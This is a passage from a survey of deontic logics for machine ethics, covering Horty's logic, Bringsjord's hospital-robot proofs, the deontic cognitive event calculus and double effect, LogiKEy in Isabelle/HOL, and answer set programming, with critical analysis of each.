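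The utilitarian content is explicit in the logic's name and in the survey's description of the values as utilities. However, the definition of obligation uses only the order of the values. It neither adds up anyone's well-being nor takes account of how likely an outcome is. Suppose a self-driving car approaches a pedestrian who may wait or step into the road:

| Car's action | Pedestrian waits | Pedestrian steps out |
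|---|---|---|
| Slows down | 9 | 9 |
| Keeps its speed | 10 | 0 |

If the pedestrian waits, keeping its speed is slightly better for the car than slowing down, so slowing down does not dominate and the car has no obligation to do it. Replacing the 0 with minus a million would not change this. The car would be obliged to slow down only if the designer gave no value to the time saved, making both actions equally good when the pedestrian waits. A utilitarian would instead weigh the possible death against the delay.

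Bringsjord and colleagues had already used Horty's logic for their hospital robots. Shea-Blymyer presents it as a way to specify norms for self-driving cars and other autonomous systems, separately from their missions, such as reaching another city. Because the norms are formulas, engineers can reason about their consequences. The survey also describes an algorithm for model checking, which tests whether a formula about the agent's obligations is true in a model of the system.

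However, real driving norms can be impossible to obey. Shea-Blymyer notes that a car with failed brakes will violate the rule to stop at a stop sign. In this logic, if the car fails to stop in every history still open, every optimal action guarantees that it doesn't stop, so the car ought not to stop. A monitor that relied on this formula would report no violation. According to the survey, the logic cannot properly express true moral dilemmas or obligations that are impossible to fulfil.

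Horty's critics also question his explanation of the problem in the gambling case. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports Danielsson's argument that very similar problems arise when no agency is involved. Uncertainty may therefore be the source of these problems, as another example shows more clearly.

### The miners

The case of the trapped miners, used earlier as a counterexample to the inheritance rule, also raises a question about information. Niko Kolodny and John MacFarlane discussed it in 2010. Ten miners are trapped together in either shaft A or shaft B. The rescuer doesn't know which and can block only one shaft. The table gives the number of survivors.

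| Rescuer's action | Miners in A | Miners in B |
|---|---|---|
| Block A | 10 | 0 |
| Block B | 0 | 10 |
| Block neither | 9 | 9 |

Most people think that she ought to block neither shaft. They also accept that if the miners are in A, she ought to block A, and that if they are in B, she ought to block B. Ranking the worlds by number of survivors supports both conditionals, but the best worlds are the two in which she happens to block the right shaft. The ranking therefore implies that she ought to block A or B, and so ought not to leave both open.

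No fixed ranking with a best world can make all three judgments true. Suppose that in every best world she blocks neither shaft. In at least one of those worlds, the miners are in A or B. Say they are in A. Since that world is among the best overall, it is also among the best where the miners are in A. But she doesn't block A there, so it is false that she ought to block A if they are in it. The same argument applies to B.

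Horty's dominance rule only partly helps. None of the three actions dominates another, so the rescuer has no obligation to block one of the shafts, but also none to leave both open. Expected value supports the usual verdict that she should leave both open. If the miners are equally likely to be in either shaft, blocking one saves five of them on average, while blocking neither saves nine. Once she learns that the miners are in A, blocking A saves all ten. The ranking of her actions changes with her information, much as in Cignarale's proposal to maximise expected deontic value.

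Another reply distinguishes two senses of "ought". Brown considers only objective rightness, which depends on what the outcomes would in fact be, and sets aside what is right given the agent's beliefs. In the objective sense, the rescuer ought to block whichever shaft contains the miners. A robot can't act on that obligation if it doesn't know where they are, so a ranking used to decide what to do has to depend on the information available to the robot.

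### What a neutral ranking still assumes

*Designing Normative Theories for Ethical and Legal Reasoning* (2019) describes a weak logic called system E, which places no conditions on the ranking of worlds, so a user who doubts that "better than" is transitive can still use it. Requiring all worlds to be comparable would not make any more formulas valid in E. *Normative Conditional Reasoning as a Fragment of HOL* (2023) examines conditions less demanding than transitivity, such as acyclicity, which only rules out cycles of strictly better worlds.

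Even E keeps one of Lewis's axioms, which says that if q is obligatory given p, and also given r, then it is obligatory given p or r. This holds because any best world where p or r holds is also among the best p-worlds or the best r-worlds, so q holds in it. The argument assumes that the comparison between two worlds stays the same when the condition changes, but it doesn't require transitivity or comparability.

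The miners case violates the principle if "given that they are in A" means that the rescuer has learned this. Blocking one of the shafts is obligatory if she knows the miners are in A, and also if she knows they are in B, but not if she knows only that they are in one or the other. Anyone who wants the rescuer to maximise expected survivors, including a consequentialist, must therefore reject a fixed ranking of worlds as a guide to action.

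## Proving that an action is permitted

A ranking of possible worlds explains what makes an obligation true, but a robot cannot inspect possible worlds. It only has access to stored sentences about its patients, its surroundings and its duties, from which a theorem prover can derive more. Bringsjord and colleagues relied on such derivations when they proposed in 2006 that a robot should act only if it can prove the act permissible.

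Besides the ethical code, the prover needs general truths about time, agents and events, and facts about the setting, such as the hospital's floor plan. Bringsjord and colleagues expected these to total no more than about four million formulas, including the code, which they thought existing provers could handle quickly enough. The proofs use natural deduction, which resembles ordinary argument, so that overseers can follow them. If the prover cannot settle whether an act is permissible, the robot stops and people decide.

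### Two robots in intensive care

Their example has two robots working overnight in an intensive care unit. The first looks after a patient who is on life support but expected to recover. It could switch off the life support to obtain organs for five people who will otherwise soon die. The second looks after a patient in severe pain, and could delay her very expensive medication to save the hospital money.

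In the best of the four possible outcomes, both patients get their treatment. Delaying the medication is bad, switching off the life support is very bad, and doing both is worst. The table uses the names harsh and humane for the four candidate codes instead of the paper's letters.

| Code | First robot's duty | Second robot's duty | Outcome if the robots do their duty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harsh | switch off life support | none | very bad or worst |
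| Extended harsh | switch off life support | delay medication | worst |
| Humane | none | give medication on time | best or very bad |
| Extended humane | keep life support on | give medication on time | best |

For each code, the prover searches for a proof that the best outcome follows. It finds one only for the extended humane code, so the method selects that code.

The codes determine what the robots ought to do, but the outcome depends on what they actually do. To connect the two, Bringsjord and colleagues assume that the robots meet all their "stringent" obligations. If a robot ought to see to it that it ought to see to it that p, then it does see to it that p. In Horty's logic, which the example uses, every duty is stringent. An agent's duties at a given moment don't depend on the action it then chooses, so if a robot has a duty, every available action guarantees that it has that duty.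 The assumption therefore means that the robots never fail in any duty, so the proof cannot be evidence that they are reliable.

The example also departs from the proposal it illustrates, because the prover checks whether a code guarantees an outcome, not whether an act is permissible. Checking permissibility gives different results. Under the harsh code, the first robot ought to switch off the life support, and whatever is obligatory is permitted, so the robot can prove that killing its patient is permissible. Under the humane code, the robot can prove nothing about switching off the life support. If doing nothing requires no proof, a robot that acts only on proofs would leave the machine running. The humane code would therefore also secure the best outcome, although the paper's method rejects it.

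### Whether the method favours a moral theory

Bringsjord and colleagues "express no preferences over ethical theories". They list utilitarianism, Kantianism and divine command theory among the possible codes, and suggest that overseers could mix theories, using a utilitarian rule for painkiller doses and a deontological one for mercy killing.

The hospital example seems to break this promise, because a code is chosen for the outcome it secures, which is how rule consequentialists choose moral rules. Bringsjord and colleagues anticipated this worry and marked the outcomes with plus and minus signs instead of numbers, to leave open how people evaluate them. The overseers could, for instance, rank switching off the life support very low because they think killing is wrong. But then they have already rejected the harsh codes, and the search only returns their decision. If someone thought it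 best to sacrifice the patient and save the money, the same search would select the extended harsh code.

This objection applies only to how the example selects a code. The general method lets people choose a code for any reason, so the method's neutrality depends on what the logic adds to their choice.

Divine command theory, on which an act is obligatory because God commands it, is a good test. Bringsjord and Joshua Taylor explored it as an approach to robot ethics in a 2012 chapter. An engineer could write a formula for each command, of the form "if God commands p, then Op". In SDL, though, some obligations don't come from any command. Necessitation makes tautologies obligatory even if God has commanded nothing, and the inheritance rule makes every logical consequence of a command obligatory. The no-conflict axiom rules out incompatible duties, so a believer who thinks God forbade killing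 and then ordered Abraham to sacrifice his son must say the order suspended the ban.

Many believers could accept all this, since an obligation to make a tautology true requires nothing of anyone. But the formula leaves out the theory's main claim, that the act is obligatory *because* God commands it. Someone who thinks that God commands acts because they are already obligatory can write the same formula, since the logic cannot express the difference between the two views.

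The method requires an ethical code, so moral particularists, who hold that no set of principles captures what is right, cannot use it. Bringsjord and colleagues acknowledge that the method is useless where people cannot formulate a code, and recommend keeping robots out of such situations when they are life-or-death.

### The deontic cognitive event calculus

The 2006 proposal did not cover what to do after somebody, such as a human colleague, had failed in a duty. The logic in the hospital example also lacked operators for what a robot believes or intends. Members of the same group later developed the deontic cognitive event calculus (DCEC), which has such operators and a conditional form of obligation. *On Automating the Doctrine of Double Effect* (Govindarajulu and Bringsjord, 2017) describes DCEC and applies it to that moral principle.

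The logic is built on the event calculus, which keeps track of fluents, the conditions that can change over time. An event can initiate or terminate a fluent, and otherwise the fluent stays as it was. Diverting a trolley at moment 3, for example, terminates "the trolley is on track 1" and initiates "the trolley is on track 2". The prover can then work out where the trolley will be at each later moment.

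DCEC adds operators that apply to whole formulas. K(a, t, φ) means that agent a knows at time t that φ, while B, D and I stand for belief, desire and intention. Other operators cover perception, communication and common knowledge. These operators can nest, as in "John believes now that Mary perceived that it was raining" (Govindarajulu and Bringsjord, *Strength Factors*, 2017).

Representing knowledge with an ordinary predicate would allow false inferences. Suppose a detective knows that the owner of the knife is the killer, but doesn't know that Moe, who owns the knife, is the killer. Ordinary logic allows "Moe" to replace "the owner of the knife" anywhere, so it would imply that the detective knows Moe is the killer. The group's theorem prover, ShadowProver, blocks this step by replacing each formula about knowledge or belief with a simple placeholder before it calls an ordinary prover.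 If the ordinary prover finds no proof, ShadowProver applies the special rules for knowledge and belief and tries again, as Govindarajulu, Bringsjord and Peveler (2019) explain in *On Quantified Modal Theorem Proving for Modeling Ethics*.

The obligation operator O(a, t, φ, χ) means that at time t, agent a ought to bring about χ in situation φ. The published grammar requires χ to state that some action happens or that it doesn't, so "the letter is mailed or the letter is burned" cannot appear after O. The list of rules also contains nothing like the inheritance rule that would derive such an obligation. However, the 2017 paper does not strictly follow this grammar. In its main example, the agent ought to ensure that two people never die, which is a combination of two conditions and not an action.

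### Meaning without possible worlds

Govindarajulu and Bringsjord reject the possible-worlds account of these operators in favour of proof-theoretic semantics, on which rules of proof give a symbol its meaning. For example, the rules for "and" allow us to infer "p and q" from p together with q, and to infer each of p and q from "p and q". On this approach, somebody who has mastered these inferences knows what "and" means, and needs no account of what makes sentences true.

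DCEC treats knowledge in the same way. An agent knows whatever it perceives, and whatever it knows is true. It also knows whatever it could prove from what it knows, an idealisation that Govindarajulu and Bringsjord think fits organisations better than people.

Obligation appears in only one of the listed rules, R14, which derives an intention from an obligation. No rule derives an obligation from anything else, so engineers have to supply the obligations as premises. If rules of proof give O its meaning, then to call something obligatory is mainly to say what an agent who recognises the obligation will intend. Non-cognitivists may prefer this account to one based on acceptable worlds, because they often explain moral words by their role in guiding action.

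Giving up possible worlds makes it harder to show that a conclusion does not follow. In the 2006 method, the answer "no" meant that a program had found a countermodel, a situation in which the premises were true and the conclusion false. Without models, a failed search for a proof may only mean that the prover ran out of time. The logic contains first-order logic, which is undecidable, so no program can determine in every case whether a proof exists. Yet parts of the group's main application depend on there being no proof of something.

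### Double effect in five clauses

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Doctrine of Double Effect* describes the doctrine as the view that it is sometimes permissible to cause harm as a foreseen side effect of doing good, even though causing the same harm as a means would be wrong. Govindarajulu and Bringsjord think that the doctrine "in a sense rises above" disputes between ethical theories, partly because people with different ethical views followed it in experiments. That is a good reason to want machines to understand the doctrine, but it doesn't make the doctrine neutral, since a strict consequentialist rejects any test that depends on intentions.

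In the formal version, an act must meet five conditions:

- F1: The act is not forbidden.
- F2: Its net benefit is greater than some threshold, γ.
- F3: The agent intends at least one good effect and no bad ones.
- F4: No bad effect is a means to a good one.
- F5: The agent would rather not be in a situation that requires the act.

The 2017 paper formalises the first four and tests them on two cases. A trolley is heading for two people who can't get out of the way. In the first case, the agent can switch it to another track, where it will kill one person. In the second, the agent can stop it only by pushing someone in front of it, which will kill him. Most versions of the doctrine allow switching and forbid pushing.

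**F1.** Let Γ be all the premises the prover has, and let ⊬ mean "does not prove". In the preprint, the condition that the act is not forbidden is

Γ ⊬ ¬O(a, t, σ, ¬happens(action(a, α), t)),

where σ is the situation and α is the act. This formula has one negation too many. O(… ¬happens …) means that the act is forbidden, and ¬O(… ¬happens …) means that it isn't. The condition as a whole therefore requires that there be no proof that the act is permitted. The table compares it with two more plausible versions, assuming that the premises are consistent.

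| Condition | Act provably permitted | Nothing provable either way | Act provably forbidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| No proof that it is permitted (preprint) | fails | passes | passes |
| No proof that it is forbidden | passes | passes | fails |
| A proof that it is permitted | passes | fails | fails |

Taken literally, the preprint's formula approves every act except those the robot can prove permissible, the reverse of the 2006 proposal. The published version of *On Automating the Doctrine of Double Effect* gives the same English explanation, "not forbidden", so the intended meaning is clear. The trolley tests could not have revealed the slip, because the only obligation the paper describes in them is to save the two people. With no norm about switching or pushing, the first two versions both pass.

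Deleting the extra negation gives the second version, under which a robot may do anything it cannot prove is forbidden. This is still much more permissive than the 2006 proposal, which corresponds to the third version.

**F2.** The net benefit is a sum over every moment from just after the act until a chosen horizon. At each moment, the formula adds the utilities of the fluents the act initiates and subtracts the utilities of those it terminates. Being dead has a utility of −1, everything else has a utility of 0, and the threshold is 0.5.

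Switching the trolley initiates one death, which counts as −1 at each moment. It doesn't literally terminate the other two people's deaths, because they were alive. Read strictly, the formula therefore gives a negative total, and switching fails the clause. If preventing a death counts as terminating one, the total is −1 + 2 = 1 at each moment, which gives the intended answer. Govindarajulu and Bringsjord probably intended a comparison of this kind, since they ran the simulation both with and without the action to help compute this clause.

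They describe the doctrine as requiring benefits to outweigh harms "by a significant amount", but a threshold of 0.5 doesn't ensure this. Deaths come in whole numbers, so the clause only requires that the act prevent more deaths than it causes, and killing 100 people to save 101 would satisfy it.

**F3.** The prover uses the agent's obligation to save the two people to derive its intention to save them. It must also fail to derive an intention to bring about anything bad. Both switching and pushing satisfy F3.

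Govindarajulu and Bringsjord give another example to show that utilities are not enough. Two self-driving cars have the same utilities, and each must hit either a person or a dog. Both hit the dog, but one has learned to like killing dogs and intends to do so whenever it can. Only the other car complies with the doctrine. A verifier therefore needs access to a machine's intentions, which they say is impossible for a complete black box. Even with a more transparent machine, the clause only requires that Γ not imply a bad intention, so the car that likes killing dogs passes if the engineers leave that liking out of Γ.

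**F4.** Someone who pushes a man in front of a trolley might claim to intend only that his body stop it, not that he die. Philosophers call this the problem of closeness. The formal version avoids it by testing whether the good effect still occurs after removing every premise that mentions a person or thing involved in the bad effect. If it doesn't, the bad effect counts as a means to the good one. Switching the trolley would still save the two people if the man on the other track were absent, but nothing would stop the trolley without the man to push. Pushing therefore fails this clause, the only one that distinguishes the two cases. The printed formula again contains a slip, since it swaps the premises to remove with the premises to keep.

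Even when corrected, the test fails if both effects involve the same person. Suppose a hospital robot gives a patient a painkiller that also makes her drowsy. Without the patient, there would be no pain relief, so the test treats her drowsiness as a means to that relief, and the robot is not permitted to give her the drug. Govindarajulu and Bringsjord note that their definition becomes less intuitive when the effects share objects, and call it a first cut. Pain relief with side effects is a very common use of the doctrine, though, so a hospital would need a better test.

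The computations were quick:

| Task | Switching | Pushing |
|---|---|---|
| Number of premises | 39 | 38 |
| Simulating events without the action | 0.591 s | 0.602 s |
| Simulating events with the action | 1.116 s | 0.801 s |
| Checking F4 | 0.49 s | 0.055 s |

Checking F1 and F3 for both cases took another 0.57 seconds in total. These times are encouraging, but the tests used fewer than 40 premises, so they are weak evidence of how the prover would perform in a hospital, let alone on the four million formulas mentioned in 2006.

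The later paper *Counterfactual Conditionals in Quantified Modal Logic* (Govindarajulu and Bringsjord, 2017) adds the missing clause. The agent must want to be in a situation that offers a harmless permissible act, and must believe that in such a situation it would not do what it is now about to do. Proving that the agent has this desire took about 0.8 seconds, and proving that it has this belief took about 8.4 seconds.

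The belief is a counterfactual, "if φ were true, ψ would be true". The prover accepts it if some subset of the premises is consistent with φ and, together with φ, implies ψ. Any such subset will do, so the prover can prove opposite counterfactuals. Suppose the trolley is on track 1, the switch points to track 1, and the trolley always goes where the switch points. Let φ be "the trolley is on track 2". The prover can keep the general rule and derive that the switch would point to track 2, or keep the fact about the switch and derive that it would still point to track 1. In the same way, an agent could prove both that it would refrain from the harmful act and that it would go ahead with it.

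### From a correct belief about duty to action

In the trolley cases, the agent intends to save the two people because of rule R14. The rule has three premises:

1. B(a, t, φ): the agent believes that it is in situation φ.
2. B(a, t, O(a, t, φ, χ)): it believes that it ought to bring about χ in that situation.
3. O(a, t, φ, χ): it really does have this obligation.

The conclusion is K(a, t, I(a, t, χ)), which means that the agent knows it intends χ. The rule still applies if the agent is wrong about the facts, but not if it is wrong about its duties. A robot that wrongly thinks there is a fire, and rightly thinks it ought to sound the alarm in a fire, will intend to sound the alarm. If it is wrong about the duty, the rule does not imply that it intends to.

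Another rule, R13, allows the inference that an agent who intends an action perceives it happening. Perception implies knowledge, and knowledge implies truth, so the action happens. Govindarajulu and Bringsjord acknowledge in their paper on counterfactuals that this leaves out agents who fail to carry out their intentions. With both rules, any agent that correctly believes it has a duty, and believes it is in the relevant situation, fulfils that duty.

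This undermines another claim about DCEC, that its conditional obligation operator blocks the standard contradictions of deontic logic. In Chisholm's story, a man ought to help his neighbours but doesn't go. If he correctly believes that he ought to go, R14 implies that he intends to go and R13 implies that he goes, so the story is contradictory again. Similarly, an agent that knew of two conflicting duties in the same situation would have to both do something and not do it. These rules have the same effect as a no-conflict axiom on agents who know their duties, though DCEC has no such axiom explicitly.

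Motivational internalism is the view that moral judgements motivate the people who make them. On this view, someone who sincerely judges that she ought to visit a sick friend must have at least some motivation to go. Many internalists accept that laziness can override this motivation, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Weakness of Will* attributes to R. M. Hare, as to Socrates, the view that nobody can do one thing while genuinely and fully holding that she ought to do another. R13 and R14 together imply this stronger view for correct moral judgements.

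Internalists normally make no exception for mistaken moral judgements, since people act on them as readily as on sound ones. The third premise of R14 is therefore an odd restriction. Suppose a doctor cancels a patient's evening tablet, but the robot still believes that it ought to deliver it. R14 gives the robot no intention to deliver the tablet, although its belief about the duty has not changed. The rule that Govindarajulu and colleagues use in a simpler calculus from 2019 has only the first two premises, so the robot has the goal of delivering the cancelled tablet. This rule is closer to internalism and describes more realistically what a robot with out-of-date instructions will do.

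The group has also studied agents that knowingly do wrong. Bringsjord, Naveen Sundar and colleagues (2014), in *Akratic robots and the computational logic thereof*, begin with a man called Jones, who knows that he ought not to drink until he passes out and sincerely wants not to, but does so anyway with his friends. Philosophers call this weakness of will, or akrasia. If R13 and R14 hold without exception, Jones cannot exist, because anyone who knows his duty correctly believes that he has it, and so fulfils it.

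One way to allow for Jones's case is to suppose that he stops believing, for the evening, that he ought not to drink. Thero (2024) considers adding to the definition of akrasia that the agent returns to her ordinary belief afterwards and so regrets what she did. If Jones's belief lapses in this way, the second premise of R14 is false and the rule no longer applies. Hare could accept this description too, but it changes the example, because Jones no longer knows that he is doing wrong while he drinks.

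An engineer may use R14 only as a specification for a robot that should act on the duties it recognises, whether or not the rule is true of people. But the prover uses R14 as a rule of inference, so it will derive that the robot intends to deliver a tablet, and with R13 that the tablet arrives, even if a faulty planner makes the robot ignore the duty. As in the hospital example, an overseer who wants to know whether a robot does its duty must check by some other means.

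## Testing many deontic logics in one theorem prover

ShadowProver was built for one family of logics, so an engineer who came to doubt those logics would need another prover. In *Designing Normative Theories for Ethical and Legal Reasoning*, Christoph Benzmüller, Xavier Parent and Leendert van der Torre avoid this by translating each deontic logic into a single, more expressive one. Their framework, LogiKEy, has separate layers for the logics, the ethical or legal theories written in them, and applications. If an application gives an absurd answer, the engineer can change the theory or replace the logic it is written in.

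The common language is higher-order logic (HOL). First-order logic can express "every patient is asleep", but HOL can also quantify over properties and functions, so it can describe the formulas and models of other logics. The proof assistant Isabelle/HOL includes Sledgehammer, which passes a conjecture to several automatic provers, and Nitpick, which looks for a model in which the conjecture is false. Nitpick can therefore show that a conclusion does not follow, which the deontic cognitive event calculus had no way to do. However, HOL is undecidable and Nitpick searches only finite models, so sometimes neither tool finds an answer.

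### Translating the obligation operator

In the translation, a sentence becomes a function from worlds to truth values. In the earlier example of the care robot, t ("she has her tablet by eight") becomes the function that assigns false to w1 and true to w2 and w3. The notation λw. … stands for the function that assigns to each world w the value of whatever follows the dot. If R w v means that world v is acceptable from world w, the operators of standard deontic logic (SDL) have these definitions:

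- ¬p is λw. ¬(p w).
- p → q is λw. (p w → q w).
- Op is λw. ∀v (R w v → p v).

To find out whether Ot is true at w1, the prover proceeds as follows:

1. It replaces Ot by its definition, λw. ∀v (R w v → t v).
2. It applies this function to w1, which gives ∀v (R w1 v → t v).
3. The worlds acceptable from w1 are w2 and w3, and t is true at both, so the statement is true.

After the second step, the formula no longer contains O and is an ordinary statement about all acceptable worlds. A formula is valid if it is true at every world. Axiom K and necessitation follow from these definitions, so the engineer doesn't have to add them. The no-conflict axiom follows only once the engineer adds seriality, ∀w ∃v R w v.

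Other logics need different definitions. System E, which places no conditions on the ranking of worlds, takes about 30 lines of code. Its O(q|p) becomes the statement that q is true at every p-world that is at least as good as all other p-worlds.

A mistake in these definitions would undermine every later result. For system E, a proof on paper shows that a formula is valid in E exactly when its translation is valid in HOL. *Many Logics, One Methodology* (Benzmüller, Kirchner and Pasetto, 2026) describes how Isabelle can check such proofs. The engineer defines the logic a second time, with formulas as data and a separate function that computes their truth values, and then proves that the two versions agree. This works for propositional modal logic and, in *First-Order Modal Logic in HOL* (2026), for a logic with quantifiers over individuals. Benzmüller, Kirchner and Pasetto leave most other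 logics for future work.

### Data that a company must erase and keep

The best-known LogiKEy experiment uses the GDPR, the European Union's data protection law. It has three norms and one fact:

1. A company must process personal data lawfully.
2. If it has processed data unlawfully, it must erase them.
3. If it has processed data lawfully, it must keep them.
4. It has processed Peter's data unlawfully.

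The third norm comes from an agreement with the customer, not from the GDPR. Let l stand for "the company processes Peter's data lawfully" and e for "the company erases the data". If we omit the condition that the GDPR protects the data, which holds at every world in the example, the SDL encoding is Ol, ¬l → Oe, O(l → ¬e) and ¬l. The second and fourth formulas imply Oe, and the first and third imply O¬e. Together, Oe and O¬e violate the no-conflict axiom.

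| Question | SDL | System E |
|---|---|---|
| Are the norms and the fact consistent? | no | yes |
| Must the company erase the data? | yes | not tested |
| Must it keep the data? | yes | not tested |
| Is it obligatory to kill Mary? | yes | no |

In standard deontic logic (SDL), the norms lead to a contradiction, from which everything follows, including a duty to kill Mary, who has nothing to do with the case. In system E, Nitpick finds a model of the norms, so they are consistent, and a countermodel to the duty to kill Mary, so that duty does not follow from them.

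The inconsistency also depends on where the engineers put O. They placed it inside the second norm and in front of the third, the literal translation that failed for Chisholm's story. If O also goes inside the third norm, as l → O¬e, the encoding is consistent in SDL and the company must erase the data, but the third norm is then trivially true of Peter's data because l is false. Benzmüller, Fuenmayor and Pasetto (2026), in *Mathematical Proof Assistants for Teaching Logic*, used Isabelle to confirm that no placement of O in Chisholm's two conditionals works. This result is better evidence against SDL than a single failed encoding.

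System E succeeds less fully than the table suggests, because the two untested questions are the ones a company would ask. The norms in E are O(l|⊤), O(e|¬l) and O(¬e|l), where ⊤ is any tautology. In the best worlds, the company processes the data lawfully and keeps them. System E therefore implies O¬e, an unconditional duty to keep the data, even though the company has already processed them unlawfully. To learn that it must erase them, the company has to ask what is obligatory given ¬l. A compliance program built on E would need an extra rule to decide which facts to include in the question.

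*Logical Modalities within the European AI Act* reports similar experiments. SDL was adequate for the Act's list of prohibited AI practices. Carmo and Jones's logic, which separates ideal from actual obligations, handled the duty to correct or withdraw a high-risk system that breaks the rules. Sledgehammer proved most of the axioms of a third logic, which covers agents and time, but Nitpick found no model of it, presumably because all its models are infinite. The test therefore could not confirm that this logic is consistent.

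Passing such tests is limited evidence for a logic. Carmo and Jones's system handled the AI Act, but Kjos-Hanssen showed that a later version of the system implies an absurd duty to get a C.

### The mere addition paradox

*Conditional normative reasoning as a fragment of HOL* (Parent and Benzmüller, 2023) used the method to study conditional obligation more generally. Isabelle solved 82 problems in under two minutes, including 40 in which Nitpick had to find a model or countermodel. For example, the provers confirmed that a single conflict between obligations makes everything obligatory when O(q|p) is defined in terms of the maximal p-worlds. Under Lewis's truth condition, Nitpick found a two-world counterexample to this claim.

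Parent and Benzmüller then turned to a puzzle by the philosopher Derek Parfit about the value of populations. Suppose population A has 100 people whose quality of life is 10. A+ has the same 100 people and another 100 at 6, whose lives are also worth living. B has 200 people, all at 9. Three claims seem plausible:

- A+ is at least as good as A, since adding lives worth living does not make things worse.
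- B is better than A+, since it has a higher average and no inequality.
- A is better than B. If it were not, similar steps would lead to a huge population whose lives are barely worth living and which is nevertheless better than A. Parfit called this the repugnant conclusion.

If "better than" is transitive, the first two claims imply that B is better than A, which contradicts the third. Larry Temkin and others have therefore proposed giving up transitivity.

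Parent and Benzmüller express the claims in deontic logic by defining "A+ is at least as good as A" as "given A or A+, A+ is permitted". They define "B is better than A+" as "given A+ or B, B is permitted and A+ is forbidden". The table shows whether the three claims are consistent under different conditions on the ranking of worlds.

| Condition on the ranking | Best = optimal | Best = maximal | Lewis's condition |
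|---|---|---|---|
| None | yes | yes | yes |
| No cycles of strictly better worlds | yes | yes | yes |
| "Strictly better" is transitive | yes | not with finitely many worlds | yes |
| "At least as good" is transitive | no | not with finitely many worlds | no |
| "At least as good" is transitive, all worlds comparable | no | no | no |
| Interval order | no | no | no |

An interval order makes all worlds comparable but allows for differences too small to notice, so a can be as good as b, and b as good as c, without a being as good as c.

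Parent and Benzmüller conclude that transitivity can be weakened instead of abandoned. This is true of the ranking of worlds, but the paradox is about populations. Whichever row of the table someone chooses, accepting all three claims means accepting that A is better than B and B is better than A+, but A is not better than A+. This means "better than" is not transitive for populations, so anyone who found that hard to accept in Temkin's proposal will find it just as hard here.

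The definitions are also open to dispute. They make the worse of two options forbidden, so choosing the better one can never go beyond duty. Someone could agree that B is better than A+ without thinking it wrong to bring about A+.

The experiments show how human work can complement automated provers. When "best" means maximal and the ranking is transitive, Sledgehammer proved the claims inconsistent for up to seven worlds but timed out on larger models. Parent and Benzmüller then proved by hand that the claims require an infinite sequence of ever better worlds. People also have to check the models that Nitpick returns. Its three-world model of the paradox includes a world whose population is both A and A+, because the encoding doesn't rule this out. The mistake is harmless here because the claims also have a model with a separate world for each population.

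### Language models that write the formulas

Someone still has to translate English into formulas, and language models can now produce a first draft. In *Logic-Parametric Neuro-Symbolic NLI*, Farjami, Redondi and Valentino (2026) combined LogiKEy with two models, GPT-4o and one from DeepSeek, and wrote 103 test cases, 47 of which use patterns of reasoning typical of bioethics. Each case has premises, a conclusion and an explanation linking them. In one case, a patient with a high fever refuses a simple, life-saving treatment, and the conclusion is that the doctor ought to treat her. The language model translates the case, and Isabelle tries to prove the conclusion. If the proof fails, the model revises the explanation, up to three times.

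The experiment compared first-order logic, SDL, system E, and Carmo and Jones's logic. GPT-4o with SDL did best, reaching a valid proof in 77.67 percent of cases. First-order logic did worst overall but was best at common-sense reasoning. Formulas in system E and in Carmo and Jones's logic were more likely to contain syntax errors.

SDL could win despite how it handles violated duties because a case counts as a success whenever the explanation, after any revisions, implies the conclusion. Those revisions may add moral premises. In the fever case, GPT-4o with SDL added that when the benefit is the primary consideration and the reason against treatment no longer counts, "you ought to give the treatment", which is very nearly the conclusion itself. The success rate therefore measures how easily a model can complete a proof in each logic, and is little evidence of which logic gets the ethics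 right.

### Where the moral content comes from

The same limit applies when people write the premises. Fuenmayor and Benzmüller used LogiKEy to check an argument by the philosopher Alan Gewirth that every agent who acts for a purpose has a right to freedom and well-being. Isabelle verified the argument, and the provers helped to find and repair some minor flaws. An axiom that connects goodness with obligation makes valid the agent's step from "my freedom and well-being are a necessary good for me" to an obligation concerning them. Verifying the argument gives someone who doubts that axiom no more reason to accept Gewirth's conclusion, but it does show her which premise to dispute.

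Choosing a logic also requires a prior judgement. Benzmüller, Parent and van der Torre recommend exploring what a logic implies and changing it if the results do not match expectations. This test is decisive when everyone shares the expectation, for example that a data protection law does not require murder. But people disagree about whether a duty lapses once nobody can fulfil it. Each side can find a logic that matches its expectations, and Isabelle will verify theorems in both logics.

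The translation itself assumes that every obligation statement is true or false at each world, because it treats Op as a function from worlds to truth values. Benzmüller, Fuenmayor and Pasetto argue that HOL is only a tool for studying other logics, so its users need not accept classical logic as the one true logic. That seems right, and non-cognitivists can still read Op as a report of what a code requires. Input/output logic is harder to translate because its norms have no truth values, but researchers have made first attempts at translating two of its operations.

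Representing sentences as functions from worlds to truth values introduces a less visible assumption, that logically equivalent sentences are interchangeable after O. In HOL, two functions that give the same value for every world are the same function, so this holds however the engineer defines O. This rules out a direct translation of logics that block Ross's inference by distinguishing between equivalent sentences. An engineer can test such a logic by representing formulas as data instead, but proofs are then harder to automate.

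## Writing norms as logic programs

LogiKEy translates a deontic logic into a more expressive one. Logic programmers usually skip the deontic logic and write norms directly as rules for a solver, most often in answer set programming (ASP). Here is a small program for a hospital robot, in which `:-` means "if":

```
due.
enter :- not wait.
wait :- not enter.
dose :- enter.
:- due, not dose.
```

The first line is the fact that medicine is due. The next two lines let the robot either enter the room or wait, because `not wait` holds when the program cannot derive `wait`. If the robot enters, the patient gets her dose. The last line is a constraint because it has nothing before the `:-`. It rules out any result in which medicine is due and the patient has no dose, but it derives nothing itself.

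To solve the program by hand, we guess a set of atoms (simple statements such as `enter`). We delete every rule with a condition `not x` where x is in the guess, then remove the `not` conditions from the other rules. The guess is an answer set if exactly the same atoms follow from the remaining rules and the guess violates no constraint.

| Guess | What follows | Answer set? |
|---|---|---|
| due, enter, dose | due, enter, dose | yes |
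| due, wait | due, wait | no, the constraint rejects it |
| due | due, enter, wait, dose | no, the guess does not match |

In the only answer set, the robot enters. ASP also has strong negation, where `-enter` means the robot definitely stays out. No answer set contains both `enter` and `-enter`.

### Trolleys, guards and sanctions

Several systems reach moral verdicts in this way without an obligation operator. Saptawijaya and Pereira's *Logic Programming Applied to Machine Ethics* uses abduction, in which a program searches for assumptions that achieve a goal. In the paper's trolley cases, the assumptions are the agent's possible decisions. A constraint rejects every decision that involves intentional killing, and a preference rule then picks the remaining decision that leads to the fewest deaths. The constraint rules out pushing a man in front of the trolley but allows diverting the trolley,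 which the preference rule selects over doing nothing.

The constraint is described as deontological and the preference as utilitarian. Because the constraint takes priority, no number of lives saved can justify an intentional killing. The programmer also defines intentional killing separately for each case, and so makes much of the moral judgment before the solver runs.

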